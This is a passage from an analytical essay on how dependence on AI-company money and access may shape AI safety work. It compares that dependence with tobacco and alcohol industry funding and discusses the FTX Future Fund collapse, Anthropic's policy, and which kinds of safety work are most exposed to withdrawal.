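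Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, also thinks that Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He believes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If he is right, the safety threshold that Anthropic met in November was also a commercial milestone. Philip Morris never had such a direct conflict, because its foundation's success would have helped the company sell its newer products.

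Commercial pressure has therefore not yet caused any clear withdrawal from AI safety. But the companies have been growing fast and raising money easily throughout the period, so the record contains no evidence of how they would treat safety work in a bad year.

### A patron that failed: the FTX Future Fund

The field has already lost one large patron. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work meant to protect humanity's long-term future. The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

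The fund's collapse is not evidence of whether AI companies will lose interest in AI safety, because the fund did not decide that the work was a waste of money or that its grantees were too critical. The collapse does show how suddenly losing a funder affects a young field. Some people had left their jobs to start organisations that they expected the fund to support. Afterwards, more people competed for the remaining money, and the other donors could be more selective.

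Bankruptcy was in one way worse than an ordinary withdrawal, because the people who recover money for a failed company's creditors can demand the return of some recent gifts. Grantees therefore worried about money they had already received. The irrevocable trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board protects it if Meta decides to withdraw support, but making a gift irrevocable does not reliably protect it from a bankrupt donor's creditors.

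Unlike FTX's collapse, a fall in AI share prices would not give anyone a claim on past grants. But it would be harder for grantees to find funders whose wealth was unaffected than it was for the Future Fund's grantees after FTX collapsed.

### Why AI safety may be different

Tobacco companies paid for work on a harm that their main product inevitably causes. AI developers are in a better position, because making a model safer can also make it more useful. The best evidence comes from a technique in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Techniques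 of this kind are now a standard part of building chatbots, and no company would stop using them to save money.

Many of the people who do AI safety work also believe in it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions a statement, "Pacing the frontier", in which more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. The signers gave up nothing by signing, and they did not ask any one company to slow down. Still, it is hard to imagine a thousand employees of a cigarette company signing something similar about smoking. Executives who need these people have a reason to keep safety work going.

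Much of the money is personal, too. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If Anthropic lost interest in safety, the founders could keep paying for research elsewhere, whereas nobody at Philip Morris was likely to replace its payments to the foundation. The pledges are not legally binding, but several of the founders cared about AI risk long before AI made them rich.

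### Why the comparison may still hold

The product argument applies to only some safety work. Customers soon notice if a coding agent deletes the wrong files, but they don't notice whether a company could stop a foreign government from stealing its model, or whether it has a good plan for controlling much more capable systems. Customers often have the least reason to pay for the work most relevant to preventing catastrophe. OpenAI's Superalignment team did this kind of work.

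Even sincere donors may steer the field. People who made their fortunes at an AI company tend to know technical researchers, and many believe that careful companies should stay at the frontier. They may therefore prefer to fund research on making powerful AI safe rather than campaigns against building it. Those campaigns could then receive less money without anyone trying to suppress them. The alcohol producers' campaigns for responsible drinking had a similar bias.

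Anthropic's policy is some evidence for this worry. Its commitments at the research threshold are mostly to research, monitoring and reporting, while the measures that might require a company to stop are recommendations for all companies. The treatment of critics is further evidence, since evaluators gained access while some groups that campaigned for binding rules received subpoenas.

However, a preference for technical research may have other causes. American private foundations can't pay for election campaigns and face strict limits on lobbying, so they would favour research even if they had no connection to AI companies. Individuals face fewer restrictions, so an engineer who has sold some shares can give to a lobbying group that a foundation has to avoid. The new personal money could therefore correct the bias as easily as deepen it. Jaan Tallinn's support for speed limits is an early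 example, and Anthropic itself paid for political advocacy in 2026.

Grant records could provide much of the answer within a few years. If donors with AI fortunes are distorting the field, groups that recommend binding limits should grow more slowly than groups that do technical research, even when they have similar track records and face the same legal restrictions. If the gap in growth closes when individuals give directly, those restrictions were probably its main cause.

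On present evidence, the comparison with other industries is weakest for money and strongest for access and promises. AI safety has donors who could keep funding it after any one company loses interest, and tobacco harm reduction and fact-checking mostly lacked such donors. But those donors can't give a closed team its computing power, let an evaluator back into a company's offices, or make Anthropic restore the promise it removed in February.

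### The most and least exposed work

In-house research on controlling future AI systems is probably the most exposed to withdrawal. It uses scarce computing power, brings in little revenue, and can be ended by a reorganisation that outsiders barely notice. Outside evaluation of unreleased models is almost as exposed, even when the evaluator has plenty of money, because each company decides how long to allow access. Outside evaluation is becoming more secure, though, because Anthropic has written outside review into its policy and would have to change that policy publicly to avoid it.

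AI companies rarely fund campaigns to slow AI, so these campaigns have little company money to lose. But they could receive a shrinking share of AI safety funding as fortunes made in AI become its main source. They are safest with many small donors, or a few large ones whose wealth doesn't depend on AI.

Safety work that customers would miss, such as making models follow instructions and resist attempts to hijack them, is the least likely to lose funding. Companies will keep paying for it even if they lose interest in preventing catastrophe. Research on models that anyone can download is also fairly secure if governments or donors outside the industry fund it, because no company can take away a model that is already public. But these models are less capable than the best ones, so studying them can't replace access to the companies that build the best models.
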